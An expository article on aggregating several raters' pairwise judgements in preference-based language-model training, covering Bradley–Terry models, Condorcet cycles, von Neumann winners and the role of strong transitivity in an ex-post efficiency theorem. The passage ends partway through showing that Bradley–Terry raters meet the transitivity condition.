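# Why transitive individual preferences matter for efficiency when pairwise judgements of several raters are aggregated

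## Raters, pairwise comparisons and preference models

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers then use these judgements to steer the model towards answers that raters like. Raters often disagree, but the developer usually has to release a single model. Social choice theory, a field that grew out of the study of voting, deals with combining many people's preferences into one decision, and researchers now apply its tools to the training of language models.

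Efficiency requires only that the collective choice not be answer b if every rater prefers answer a to it. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model built from averaged comparisons comes close to meeting this requirement. Given enough data, the model picks answers like b only with small probability. The theorem assumes that each rater's own preferences are transitive, which means roughly that a rater who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The guarantee still holds if the preferences of the group as a whole form a cycle, which can happen even when every rater is consistent.

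### How comparisons become a policy

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Raters first label pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer to a prompt a single number, so that the answers raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The result is a policy, which gives a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. Social choice theorists call such a distribution a lottery and the answers alternatives.

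Raters include more than paid annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as sources of preference labels. Zhong and colleagues use "party" for any persistent source of preferences, which can be one person or a stakeholder group with several people labelling on its behalf.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often raters disagree in two datasets with several labels for each pair. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. These counts leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Over 75% of the disagreement had to do not with error but with things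 like an answer's length or complexity, or with a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers ran to 356 and 53 words, so it is hard to see which label would be correct.

Developers often train on the majority label for each pair. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels. In both cases, the models favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. The training procedure therefore resolves disagreements by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. Halpern and colleagues also conclude, from theory, that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward model is a way of aggregating their preferences, even if the developer doesn't describe it that way.

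Researchers are working on giving different people different models, for example by fitting a separate reward model to each cluster of annotators. This doesn't settle every dispute, because some preferences concern what other people receive. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls these "nosy" preferences and gives the example of not wanting others to see bomb-building instructions. Someone with that preference gains little from a personal model that refuses only their own requests. Somebody still has to choose one collective policy for such questions and for any default that everybody shares.

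### The margin and its average

Fix a prompt, and let P_m(a ≻ b) be the probability that rater m prefers alternative a to alternative b. For a single person this can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because people give different answers on different days. For a group it also reflects how many members side with a. The margin rescales this probability:

N_m(a,b) = 2 · P_m(a ≻ b) − 1

A rater who always picks a has margin 1, one who always picks b has margin −1, and a coin-flipper has margin 0. Picking a seven times out of ten gives 0.4. Since P_m(b ≻ a) = 1 − P_m(a ≻ b), swapping the two alternatives flips the sign:

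N_m(b,a) = 2 · (1 − P_m(a ≻ b)) − 1 = −N_m(a,b)

Mathematicians call this property skew symmetry. Half of a rater's table of margins therefore fixes the other half, and every alternative has margin 0 against itself. Zhong and colleagues took this kind of table from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from repeated pairwise contests, which treats the table as the payoffs of a symmetric two-player game. Its solution is the von Neumann winner, a lottery that no other lottery beats in average margin, and this is the policy that Zhong and colleagues try to learn. (Other papers often use "preference matrix" for the table of probabilities, so a 0.5 there is a 0 here.)

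With M raters, the collective margin is the plain average:

N(a,b) = (N_1(a,b) + … + N_M(a,b)) / M

The average is skew-symmetric too, because each term is. Here is an invented case with two raters and three alternatives.

| Margin | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rater 1 picks a over b 80% of the time and rater 2 only 30% of the time, so a is barely ahead on average. Both raters prefer a to c and b to c. The theorem concerns answers like c, which a sensible collective policy should hardly ever produce.

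The weight given to each rater can change which option the group seems to prefer. Suppose rater 2 labelled the pair a, b three times as often as rater 1, and the developer pooled all the labels. The pooled margin would be (0.6 − 3 × 0.4) / 4 = −0.15, so the group would seem to prefer b instead of a. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by calculating each rater's margin before averaging, so that a rater who supplies more labels gets no extra weight. They acknowledge that equal weighting is a normative choice and that other weights could be defended.

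Averaging also discards information. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population has rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 for alternatives A, B and C, and the other half has the reverse. B seems a natural compromise, but the pooled comparisons are even on every pair, so a reward model fitted to them cannot single out B. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue for learning each party's rewards separately and then combining them, for instance by maximising the reward of the worst-off party, which does select B. This approach requires rewards to combine. The paper's other method, which averages margins, does not select B either, because every average margin is 0 and every lottery therefore ties with every other. The efficiency guarantee does not help, because there is no alternative that everybody would trade for another.

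### Two models of the comparisons

To predict comparisons that no rater has made, a developer needs a model of preference probabilities. The standard model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, assumes that each alternative has a hidden reward r. A general preference model has no reward and requires only that the two probabilities for a pair sum to one.

Bradley–Terry model: P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

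General preference model: P(a ≻ b) = any number from 0 to 1, with P(b ≻ a) = 1 − P(a ≻ b)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a convenient approximation that yields a simple loss function, and does not claim that human values are literally a single number. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a general preference model, a network that takes the prompt and both answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers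 one answer to the other.

In an example from their appendix, three alternatives x, y and z have rewards log 9, log 2 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives x a 9/11 chance against y, y a 2/3 chance against z, and x a 9/10 chance against z. In odds these are 4.5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 9 to 1, and 4.5 × 2 = 9. The odds always multiply along the chain in this model, so two of the probabilities determine the third. A general preference model has no such rule, so it could keep the 9/11 and the 2/3 and put the chance of x against z at 0.6, or at 0.2. For ten alternatives, the Bradley–Terry model has 9 free parameters and the general model has 45.

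At 0.6, a reward function can still rank the alternatives correctly as x, y, z, but the Bradley–Terry formula can't match all three percentages. At 0.2, the majority preferences form a cycle, because x usually beats y, y usually beats z, and z usually beats x. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, with the logistic formula or any other, because the rewards would have to satisfy r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when the majorities contain no exact ties or cycles, some reward function gets the direction of every majority preference right.

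A rater whose choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula therefore cannot have circular preferences. General preference models can represent such preferences, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does so by giving each answer a position in a multidimensional space instead of a single score. Representing a cycle does not establish whether it comes from a confused rater or from averaging several raters' judgements.

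### Cycles in a group of consistent raters

Munos and colleagues give a three-person example of a cycle that comes entirely from the averaging. Each person scores three answers, y1, y2 and y3, and always prefers the one with the higher score. The table shows the scores and the resulting margins.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Ranking | N_m(y1,y2) | N_m(y2,y3) | N_m(y3,y1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
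| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y3, y1, y2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y2, y3, y1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y1, y2, y3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each person has a strict ranking, so each person's preferences are transitive, but the group's majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Persons 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, persons 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. Each majority is 2/3, so each average margin is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Adding up the scores doesn't produce a winner either, since each answer totals 15.

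A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes cannot represent the cycle. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an unconstrained reward for each answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by how often they win against a randomly drawn opponent. If the three answers come up equally often, each wins half its contests, so their rewards are equal and the model predicts 1/2 for pairs on which the group splits two to one. The general preference model can represent the 2/3 probabilities exactly, and the von Neumann winner gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

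The theorem of Zhong and colleagues holds for this group. If we add a fourth answer, d, that each person ranks immediately below y1, the majorities among the original three answers still form the same cycle. The von Neumann winner still assigns probability one third to each of y1, y2 and y3, and it assigns zero to d.

Liu and colleagues examine how easily group cycles arise. In their simulation with three alternatives, about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. This figure is not an estimate of the rate in real datasets. With at least three raters drawing rankings uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as alternatives are added. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people's rankings are not uniformly random, so they also prove a version in which some alternatives are more likely to rank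 high than others, within fixed limits. Cycles are therefore to be expected when there are many answers of roughly comparable appeal. All of these results assume that each rater has a strict ranking, so the theorem's condition still holds.

Conversely, a group can show no cycle even though none of its raters is transitive. If two raters have circular preferences that run in opposite directions with equally strong margins, their margins average to 0 on every pair. The averages alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the individual raters are transitive. Three raters who each have circular preferences with margins of 1/3 produce the same averages for y1, y2 and y3 as the three consistent raters in the table. Checking the theorem's condition requires data that record who made each comparison.

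Whether the theorem applies also depends on who counts as a rater. Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a stakeholder group, in which case the group's combined preferences must be transitive. If the three people in the table form one party, its combined preferences are a cycle with a margin of 1/3 at each step. The party therefore fails the condition, even though no individual's preferences have changed.

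## The von Neumann winner and how it is learned from ratings

Averaging the raters' margins gives one number N(a,b) for each pair of alternatives, but a policy has to choose among all the alternatives at once. Zhong and colleagues make that choice by treating the table of average margins as a game. Two players each pick a lottery over the alternatives, p for the first player and q for the second. If p yields a and q yields b, the second player pays the first N(a,b). The first player therefore gains when the raters on average prefer a, and loses when they prefer b. The first player's expected gain is

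pᵀNq = the sum over all a and b of p(a) · q(b) · N(a,b)

The von Neumann winner is the first player's max-min strategy, the lottery p with the best worst-case result against any q.

### Why a winner always exists

No lottery can guarantee its player more than zero, because the opponent can copy it. A lottery's expected gain against itself is 0, since the term for a against b cancels the term for b against a. By the same argument, the second player cannot hold the first below zero, because the first player could copy q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 connects the two facts. In a finite zero-sum game, the most that the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second player can hold them. Both quantities are therefore 0, and some lottery p* achieves it:

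p*ᵀNq ≥ 0 for every lottery q

This holds for any table of average margins, with or without cycles. If we draw one answer from p* and another from any rival policy, then show both to a rater chosen at random, the rater prefers the first answer at least half the time. We only need to test a lottery against each single alternative to check that it is a winner, because every rival lottery is a mixture of those alternatives.

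There can be more than one von Neumann winner, for example when all the average margins are 0. But if one alternative beats each of the others (a Condorcet winner), the only von Neumann winner is the lottery that gives that alternative probability 1, because every other lottery loses to it.

The size of the majority makes no difference here. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it always wins, and 40% of the people get their last choice every time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this kind of rule never leaves a significant part of the population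 consistently unhappy, which fairly describes the cycle it discusses but not the colour example.

### Three alternatives in a cycle

When three alternatives form a cycle, we can work out the winner by hand. Suppose a beats b by a margin u, b beats c by v, and c beats a by w, with all three margins positive. A lottery p is a winner if none of the alternatives beats it:

Against a: w · p(c) − u · p(b) ≥ 0

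Against b: u · p(a) − v · p(c) ≥ 0

Against c: v · p(b) − w · p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the first line by v, the second by w and the third by u, then add them. Everything on the left cancels, so the total is 0. Three non-negative numbers that add up to 0 must each be 0, so all three lines are equalities. Solving them gives

p(a) = v / (u + v + w), p(b) = w / (u + v + w), p(c) = u / (u + v + w)

The probability of each alternative is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, suppose raters prefer a to b 80% of the time, b to c 60% of the time and c to a 60% of the time. The margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a and b each get probability 0.2 and c gets 0.6. Although c has only one narrow win and one narrow loss, it gets the highest probability because a's large win over b makes a attractive to the opponent, and only c beats a.

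The von Neumann winner depends only on the ratios between the margins. In a cycle of three alternatives, each gets probability one third, whether every majority is 51% or all raters agree on every pair.

Munos and colleagues use a cycle to argue that this solution is less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in the population. They imagine three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of answers. The first type prefers y2 to y1 and makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, for a small ε, while each of the other two makes up 1/3 + ε/2. The rule above then gives y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε and the other two answers 1/3 + ε/2 each, which matches the equilibrium they report. As ε passes through zero, these probabilities barely change, whereas a policy that maximises a fitted reward switches from always choosing y1 to always choosing y2.

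This stability does not extend to cases with a Condorcet winner. In the two-rater example of the previous section, a led b by 0.1 under equal weights but trailed by 0.15 when rater 2's extra labels counted. That change would shift all of the von Neumann winner's probability from a to b.

### From maximal lotteries to self-play

Social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Miroslav Dudík and co-authors introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). Swamy and colleagues treat "minimax winner" as another name for the same idea.

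Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in "Nash learning from human feedback". They look for a policy that a general preference model prefers to every rival policy. Their payoffs are probabilities instead of margins, so the value of their game is 1/2 instead of 0, but the solutions are the same. A language model can produce far too many answers to list in a payoff table, so they train the policy against another policy, using the preference model to compare their answers.

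Swamy and colleagues show that a single policy can do this by competing against itself. Their proof uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds is no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The usual approach trains two players that each use such an algorithm against each other. But the game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and follow the same procedure remain identical, and one is enough. After T rounds, the average of the policy's successive versions is an approximate winner, with an error of at most 2 · Reg(T) / T, where Reg(T) is the total regret. In practice, the method samples several outputs, compares them in pairs using a preference model, and rewards each output by the share of comparisons it wins. The experiments covered simulated control tasks, not language models.

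Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning and its variants, including the self-play method, approximate maximal lotteries, a concept from the older literature on voting. Results about maximal lotteries therefore carry over, at least approximately, to policies trained this way. For example, if the same lottery is a winner for two separate groups of raters, it is also a winner for the two groups together. This follows from the definition, because an average of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Swamy and colleagues point out that this property is useful for developers who want to combine preference datasets.

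In 2016 Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig characterised maximal lotteries by identifying a set of conditions that only this rule satisfies. Their proof described a population only by the fraction of voters holding each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) transfers the result to the standard setting with a finite number of voters and weakens the continuity condition. The finite setting is closer to preference data, which always come from a finite number of raters.

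### Learning the winner from a fixed dataset

The self-play methods can keep asking a preference model for new comparisons. Zhong and colleagues consider a developer who has only a fixed set of past comparisons, labelled with the rater who made each one. Some pairs may have very few comparisons, so an alternative can look good by luck. Their Algorithm 2 corrects for this by being pessimistic about uncertain margins. It handles each prompt s as follows:

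1. For each rater m and each pair a, b, estimate the rater's margin as the number of times the rater chose a, minus the number of times the rater chose b, divided by the total. If the rater never compared the pair, set the estimate to 0.
2. Average these estimates over the M raters with equal weights. Call the result N_s(a,b).
3. Calculate a confidence bonus B_s(a,b) = √(2 log(4MSA²/δ) / k), where k is the smallest number of times that any rater compared a with b at this prompt (or 1 if some rater never did).
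4. Subtract the bonus from the estimate for every pair of different alternatives, and find the max-min strategy of the resulting game.

The bonus uses the same symbols as the theorem below. Despite its name, the algorithm subtracts the bonus, which is large enough that, with high probability, every true average margin is at least N_s(a,b) − B_s(a,b). The bonus for a pair depends on the rater who compared that pair the fewest times, because all raters count equally in the average. A single rater who skipped a pair can therefore make the algorithm treat that pair as almost unknown, however many labels the others supplied.

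Solving the game in the last step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program chooses the probabilities p(a) and a number v, and makes v as large as possible subject to one constraint for each alternative b:

the sum over a of p(a) · (N_s(a,b) − B_s(a,b)) ≥ v

The subtraction lowers both N_s(a,b) and N_s(b,a), so the pessimistic table is no longer skew-symmetric, and the value of its game can be below zero.

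### How close the learned policy comes

Let N* be the table of true average margins and p̂ the lottery that the algorithm returns. In Theorem 4.1, Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, p̂ is an ε-approximate winner at every prompt:

p̂ᵀN*q ≥ −ε for every lottery q, where ε = 8A · log(4MSA²/δ) · √(C*/n)

Here A is the number of alternatives, M the number of raters, S the number of prompts and n the number of comparisons from each rater. The developer chooses δ, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

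The remaining symbol, C*, measures how well the dataset covers the comparisons that matter. For a given prompt, pair and rival, consider the ratio between the probability that the pair comes up when the true winner plays against that rival and the probability that a randomly drawn comparison in the dataset concerns that prompt and pair. C* is the largest such ratio over all prompts, pairs and rivals. It is finite only if the data include comparisons between each alternative that the true winner uses and every other alternative, but the data need not include comparisons between two alternatives that the winner never uses.

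The error of p̂ depends only on the pairs that the true winner p* meets. The true worst case of p̂ is at least as good as its worst case in the pessimistic game. This is at least as good as the worst case of p* in the same game, because the algorithm chose p̂ as the best lottery there. Since the true margin of p* against any rival is at least 0, p* loses in the pessimistic game by at most twice the bonus on the pairs it meets.

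Because ε shrinks as 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The number of prompts affects ε both through a logarithm and through C*. With S equally likely prompts, each prompt receives 1/S of the data, so C* is at least S, and ε grows at least as fast as √S. The guarantee therefore suits a modest number of prompts that recur many times. Zhong and colleagues confine this part of their analysis to finite tables and list scalable methods for large spaces of answers as future work.

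### What the simulation tests

Zhong and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small simulated problem with one prompt, three alternatives and two raters. Rater 1 has rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 for a1, a2 and a3, and rater 2 has rewards of 0.2, 1 and 0. Both raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, although the algorithm sees only their choices. Rater 1 supplies n comparisons and rater 2 supplies 2n, spread evenly over the three pairs. The simulation ran 500 times for each n from 400 to 4,000, in steps of 400. These are the true margins:

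| Margin | a1 against a2 | a1 against a3 | a2 against a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Rater 2 | −0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Equal weights | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| All labels pooled | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, a1 narrowly beats a2 and is the von Neumann winner. It also has the highest total reward, as is always true of the winner when there are one or two Bradley–Terry raters. Pooling the labels gives rater 2 twice the influence and makes a2 the winner.

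Zhong and colleagues measured what they call game-value suboptimality, which is how much the learned lottery would lose to its strongest rival under the equal-weight margins. As n grew, this loss fell towards zero for their algorithm but not for the pooled method, because always choosing a2 loses to a1 by 0.021 however much data there is.

It also shows how cautious the algorithm is. By the formula above, the bonus is about 0.33 at n = 400 and 0.10 at n = 4,000, both much larger than the 0.02 margin between a1 and a2. With the true margins in place of estimates, the algorithm gives a1 a probability of only 53% at n = 400 and 60% at n = 4,000, with the rest on a2. It would need about 99,000 comparisons from rater 1 to choose a1 every time. Zhong and colleagues found that half the bonus would have covered the true margins in at least 99.4% of runs, and they call the full bonus conservative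 here.

The theorem is even more conservative. In this problem C* is 3, and with δ = 0.05, ε is about 4.8 at n = 4,000. No margin can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing until n reaches roughly 91,000. It is useful for showing how the error shrinks as n grows, but its constants are too large for a developer to use it to decide how much data to collect.

The simulation does not test efficiency. It reports game value, not the probability that the learned policy gives to a3, which would have measured inefficiency directly because both raters prefer a1 to a3. A lottery with 97% on a1 and 3% on a3 would lose to a1 by only about 0.008, so a policy can score well on game value and still be somewhat inefficient. The simulation also has no cycle, either within a rater's preferences or in the average margins, which rank the alternatives in the order a1, a2, a3.

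### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Munos and colleagues add such a penalty to the game. If μ is the reference policy, γ the weight of the penalty and P(π ≻ π′) the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′, the first player's payoff becomes

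P(π ≻ π′) − γ · KL(π, μ) + γ · KL(π′, μ)

The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. This settles ties, but the reference policy μ determines how. If the raters are evenly split on every pair, the equilibrium is μ.

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm converges to this equilibrium. At each step, the policy competes against a blend of its current version and the reference policy μ. They tested a version on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. In 59.8% of comparisons, the judge preferred a policy trained against a blend with a small share of the reference to one trained by ordinary RLHF. The figure was 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for a policy trained only to beat the reference. They warn against treating these results as a comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two used different learned models and the settings were not tuned. Still, the 14.8%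 figure suggests that learning to beat one fixed opponent is a poor substitute for seeking a policy that no opponent beats.

The penalised equilibrium is generally not a von Neumann winner. It satisfies

π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / γ)

so every answer that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, even if every rater prefers something else. Take two answers, a and d, and suppose that every rater always prefers a. The von Neumann winner never produces d. With the penalty, the odds of a against d are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(1/(2γ)), which is about 148 when γ is 0.1. If the reference policy produces the two answers equally often, d ends up with less than 1%. But if it produces d 99% of the time, d still has a probability of 40% after training. Halving γ to 0.05 would bring this below half a percent.

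Zhong and colleagues remark, without proof, that their suboptimality results extend to the penalised case with an additional error term proportional to γ. Their efficiency theorem covers only the policy without the penalty.

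## Ex-post efficiency and individual transitivity defined

The von Neumann winner depends only on the average margins, but to check whether a policy is efficient we need each rater's own margins. An alternative a Pareto-dominates b if every rater finds a at least as good as b and at least one rater finds it better:

N_m(a,b) ≥ 0 for every rater m, and N_m(a,b) > 0 for at least one rater

In the first section's two-rater table, a and b both dominate c. Rater 2 prefers b to a, so a does not dominate b, even though its average margin over b is 0.1.

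A lottery is ex-post efficient if it gives probability zero to every Pareto-dominated alternative. *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) uses this standard definition. "Ex post" means "after the event", so whichever answer the lottery produces, no other answer would be better for one rater without being worse for another.

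Ex-post efficiency does not require fairness. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, always choosing blue is ex-post efficient because three people rank it first, even though the other two rank it last.

### The approximate version

A policy learned from limited data will rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore call a lottery τ-approximately ex-post efficient at a prompt if each Pareto-dominated alternative has probability at most τ.

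The limit applies to the probability of each dominated alternative separately, not to their total probability. Suppose 1,000 of the possible answers are dominated and τ is 0.001. A lottery that spreads its probability evenly over those 1,000 answers satisfies the definition, although every answer it produces is dominated. Language models can produce a huge number of poor answers, so τ guarantees a low total probability of dominated answers only if it is small compared with one divided by their number.

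Zhong and colleagues contrast their definition with one that Zeng and Psomas published in 2020, which requires every answer the policy gives to be approximately efficient. A policy that gives a terrible answer 1% of the time can pass the test of Zhong and colleagues with τ = 0.01, but it fails the test of Zeng and Psomas. Conversely, a policy that always gives an answer slightly worse than another for everyone can pass the test of Zeng and Psomas, but it fails the other for any τ below 1. (For their reward-based method, Zhong and colleagues use a different notion, which limits how much one party could gain without loss to the others.)

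### Efficient answers in an inefficient lottery

A lottery can be ex-post efficient even if every rater would exchange it for another lottery, because ex-post efficiency considers each answer separately. Economists use stochastic dominance to compare lotteries when they know only a rater's ranking. Lottery p stochastically dominates lottery q for a rater if, for every answer x, p is at least as likely as q to produce an answer the rater likes at least as much as x. Equivalently, p has at least as high an expected utility as q for every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery stochastically dominates it for every rater and is strictly better for at least one.

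Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people and four alternatives.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | c | b | d |
| Person 2 | b | d | a | c |
| Person 3 | a | d | b | c |
| Person 4 | b | c | a | d |

No alternative dominates another, because for any two alternatives, somebody prefers the first and somebody else prefers the second. Every lottery over these alternatives is therefore ex-post efficient, including the one that gives each a probability of 1/4. But everybody would do better with a coin toss between a and b, which gives them their first choice half the time and their third choice the other half. The even lottery gives them each of their four choices a quarter of the time.

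A coin toss between c and d is worse still, since it gives everyone either their second or their last choice, even though always choosing c and always choosing d are both SD-efficient. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, point out that a group that compromises by randomising between two efficient options can end up with an inefficient lottery. They also show that this problem affects random serial dictatorship, a well-known procedure that puts people in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the options to their favourites among those left. The procedure never selects a dominated outcome, but its overall lottery can fail to be SD-efficient.

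The von Neumann winner avoids the problem in the four-person example. Alternatives a and b tie with each other, and each beats c and d by three people to one, a margin of 0.5. Any lottery that gives c or d positive probability therefore loses to a, so the winners are exactly the mixtures of a and b. More generally, a theorem in Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, implies that the von Neumann winner is always SD-efficient if every rater has a fixed ranking. It also meets a stricter standard under which raters compare whole lotteries pairwise.

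The efficiency theorem of Zhong and colleagues covers only ex-post efficiency, so it would allow a coin toss between c and d. Their separate bound on how much the learned lottery can lose to a rival rules out that coin toss when ε is below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found that the two kinds of efficiency can differ only when there are at least four alternatives.

### Ties and duplicate answers

Zhong and colleagues define Pareto dominance more loosely than is standard. Under their Definition 4.2, an alternative a dominates b if N_m(a,b) ≥ 0 for every rater, even if no rater strictly prefers a. Read literally, this makes every alternative dominate itself, since its margin against itself is 0. Requiring a and b to be different solves that problem but leaves another.

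Suppose the only two answers are "It is five o'clock" and "It's five o'clock", and no rater prefers either one. All the margins are 0, so each answer dominates the other under Definition 4.2. A τ-approximately efficient lottery would therefore have to give each answer a probability of at most τ. The two probabilities add up to 1, so no lottery can satisfy the definition for any τ below 1/2, even though these raters' preferences are transitive. The theorem bounds τ by a quantity that shrinks to zero as the data grow, so it cannot hold with the definition as written.

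The proof in the appendix uses a stricter definition. It assumes that N_m(a,b) ≥ 0 for every rater and that "the inequality holds for some specific m". This must mean that the inequality is strict for that rater, because the proof then concludes that the average margin N(a,b) is above zero. This stricter definition is the standard one, and under it neither of the two duplicate answers dominates the other.

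Near-duplicates still affect how useful the guarantee is. The bound that the proof reaches is

p̂(b) ≤ √(ε / N(a,b))

where p̂(b) is the probability that the learned lottery gives to b. The theorem's statement hides N(a,b) in a constant. For any finite table of alternatives this constant is finite, but it grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. Suppose we want to be sure that b has a probability of at most 10%. If every rater always prefers a, the margin is 1 and ε must be at most 0.01. Now suppose that nine of ten raters are indifferent and the tenth picks a 51% of the time. The average margin is then 0.002, and ε must be at most 0.00002. Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, this takes 250,000 times as much data.

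That matters little if the raters barely care which of the two answers they get. But the average margin is also small when one rater in a thousand always prefers a and the rest are indifferent, and that one rater may care a great deal. One way to make the guarantee uniform would be to count b as dominated only if N(a,b) is also at least a fixed threshold η. Every dominated answer would then have probability at most √(ε/η).

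### Degrees of transitivity

Transitivity is simple for a rater who always follows a strict ranking, because every margin between two different answers is 1 or −1. Real raters are less consistent, so psychologists and statisticians define transitivity using probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a rater picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then the rater picks x over z at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) explains that the rater's majority choices then form a ranking, possibly with ties. Stronger versions also constrain how decisive the choice between x and z is.

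| Degree | If N_m(x,y) ≥ 0 and N_m(y,z) ≥ 0, then N_m(x,z) is at least | Lowest chance of x over z if the other two chances are 90% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% |
| Moderate | the smaller of the two margins | 70% |
| Strong | the larger of the two margins | 90% |

The strong version fits the idea that answers lie on a scale. If x is above y and y is above z, then x and z are further apart than either neighbouring pair, so the rater should find it at least as easy to choose between x and z.

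These differences also affect how much a statistician can learn from a given amount of data. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that under strong transitivity, a statistician can estimate the full table of preference probabilities almost as accurately as under a model like Bradley–Terry. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption. The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues doesn't benefit from the greater accuracy that strong transitivity allows, because it estimates each pair separately, so they need transitivity only for efficiency.

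### The theorem requires strong transitivity

Zhong and colleagues simply call their condition transitivity:

if N_m(x,y) ≥ 0, then N_m(x,z) ≥ N_m(y,z) for every alternative z

In words, if a rater likes x at least as much as y, then x must do at least as well as y against every third answer. This is equivalent to the strong version in the table.

The condition implies strong transitivity. Suppose N_m(x,y) ≥ 0 and N_m(y,z) ≥ 0. Applying the condition to x and y gives N_m(x,z) ≥ N_m(y,z). Applying it to y and z, with x as the third answer, gives N_m(y,x) ≥ N_m(z,x), and flipping both signs gives N_m(x,z) ≥ N_m(x,y). So N_m(x,z) is at least as large as both N_m(x,y) and N_m(y,z).

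Conversely, suppose a rater is strongly transitive and N_m(x,y) ≥ 0. For any third answer z there are three possibilities:

- If N_m(y,z) ≥ 0, strong transitivity directly gives N_m(x,z) ≥ N_m(y,z).
- If N_m(y,z) is negative and N_m(x,z) is not, the inequality is obvious.
- If both are negative, the rater prefers z to x and likes x at least as much as y. Strong transitivity then gives N_m(z,y) ≥ N_m(z,x), which is the same inequality with the signs flipped.

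A rater who always follows a fixed ranking meets the condition. Suppose x is above y. If z is below x, then N_m(x,z) is 1, the largest possible margin. If z is above x, it is also above y, so N_m(x,z) and N_m(y,z) are both −1.

A Bradley–Terry rater also qualifies. Such a rater's margin is

N_m(x,z) = 2 · F(r(x) − r(z)) − 1, where F is the logistic function

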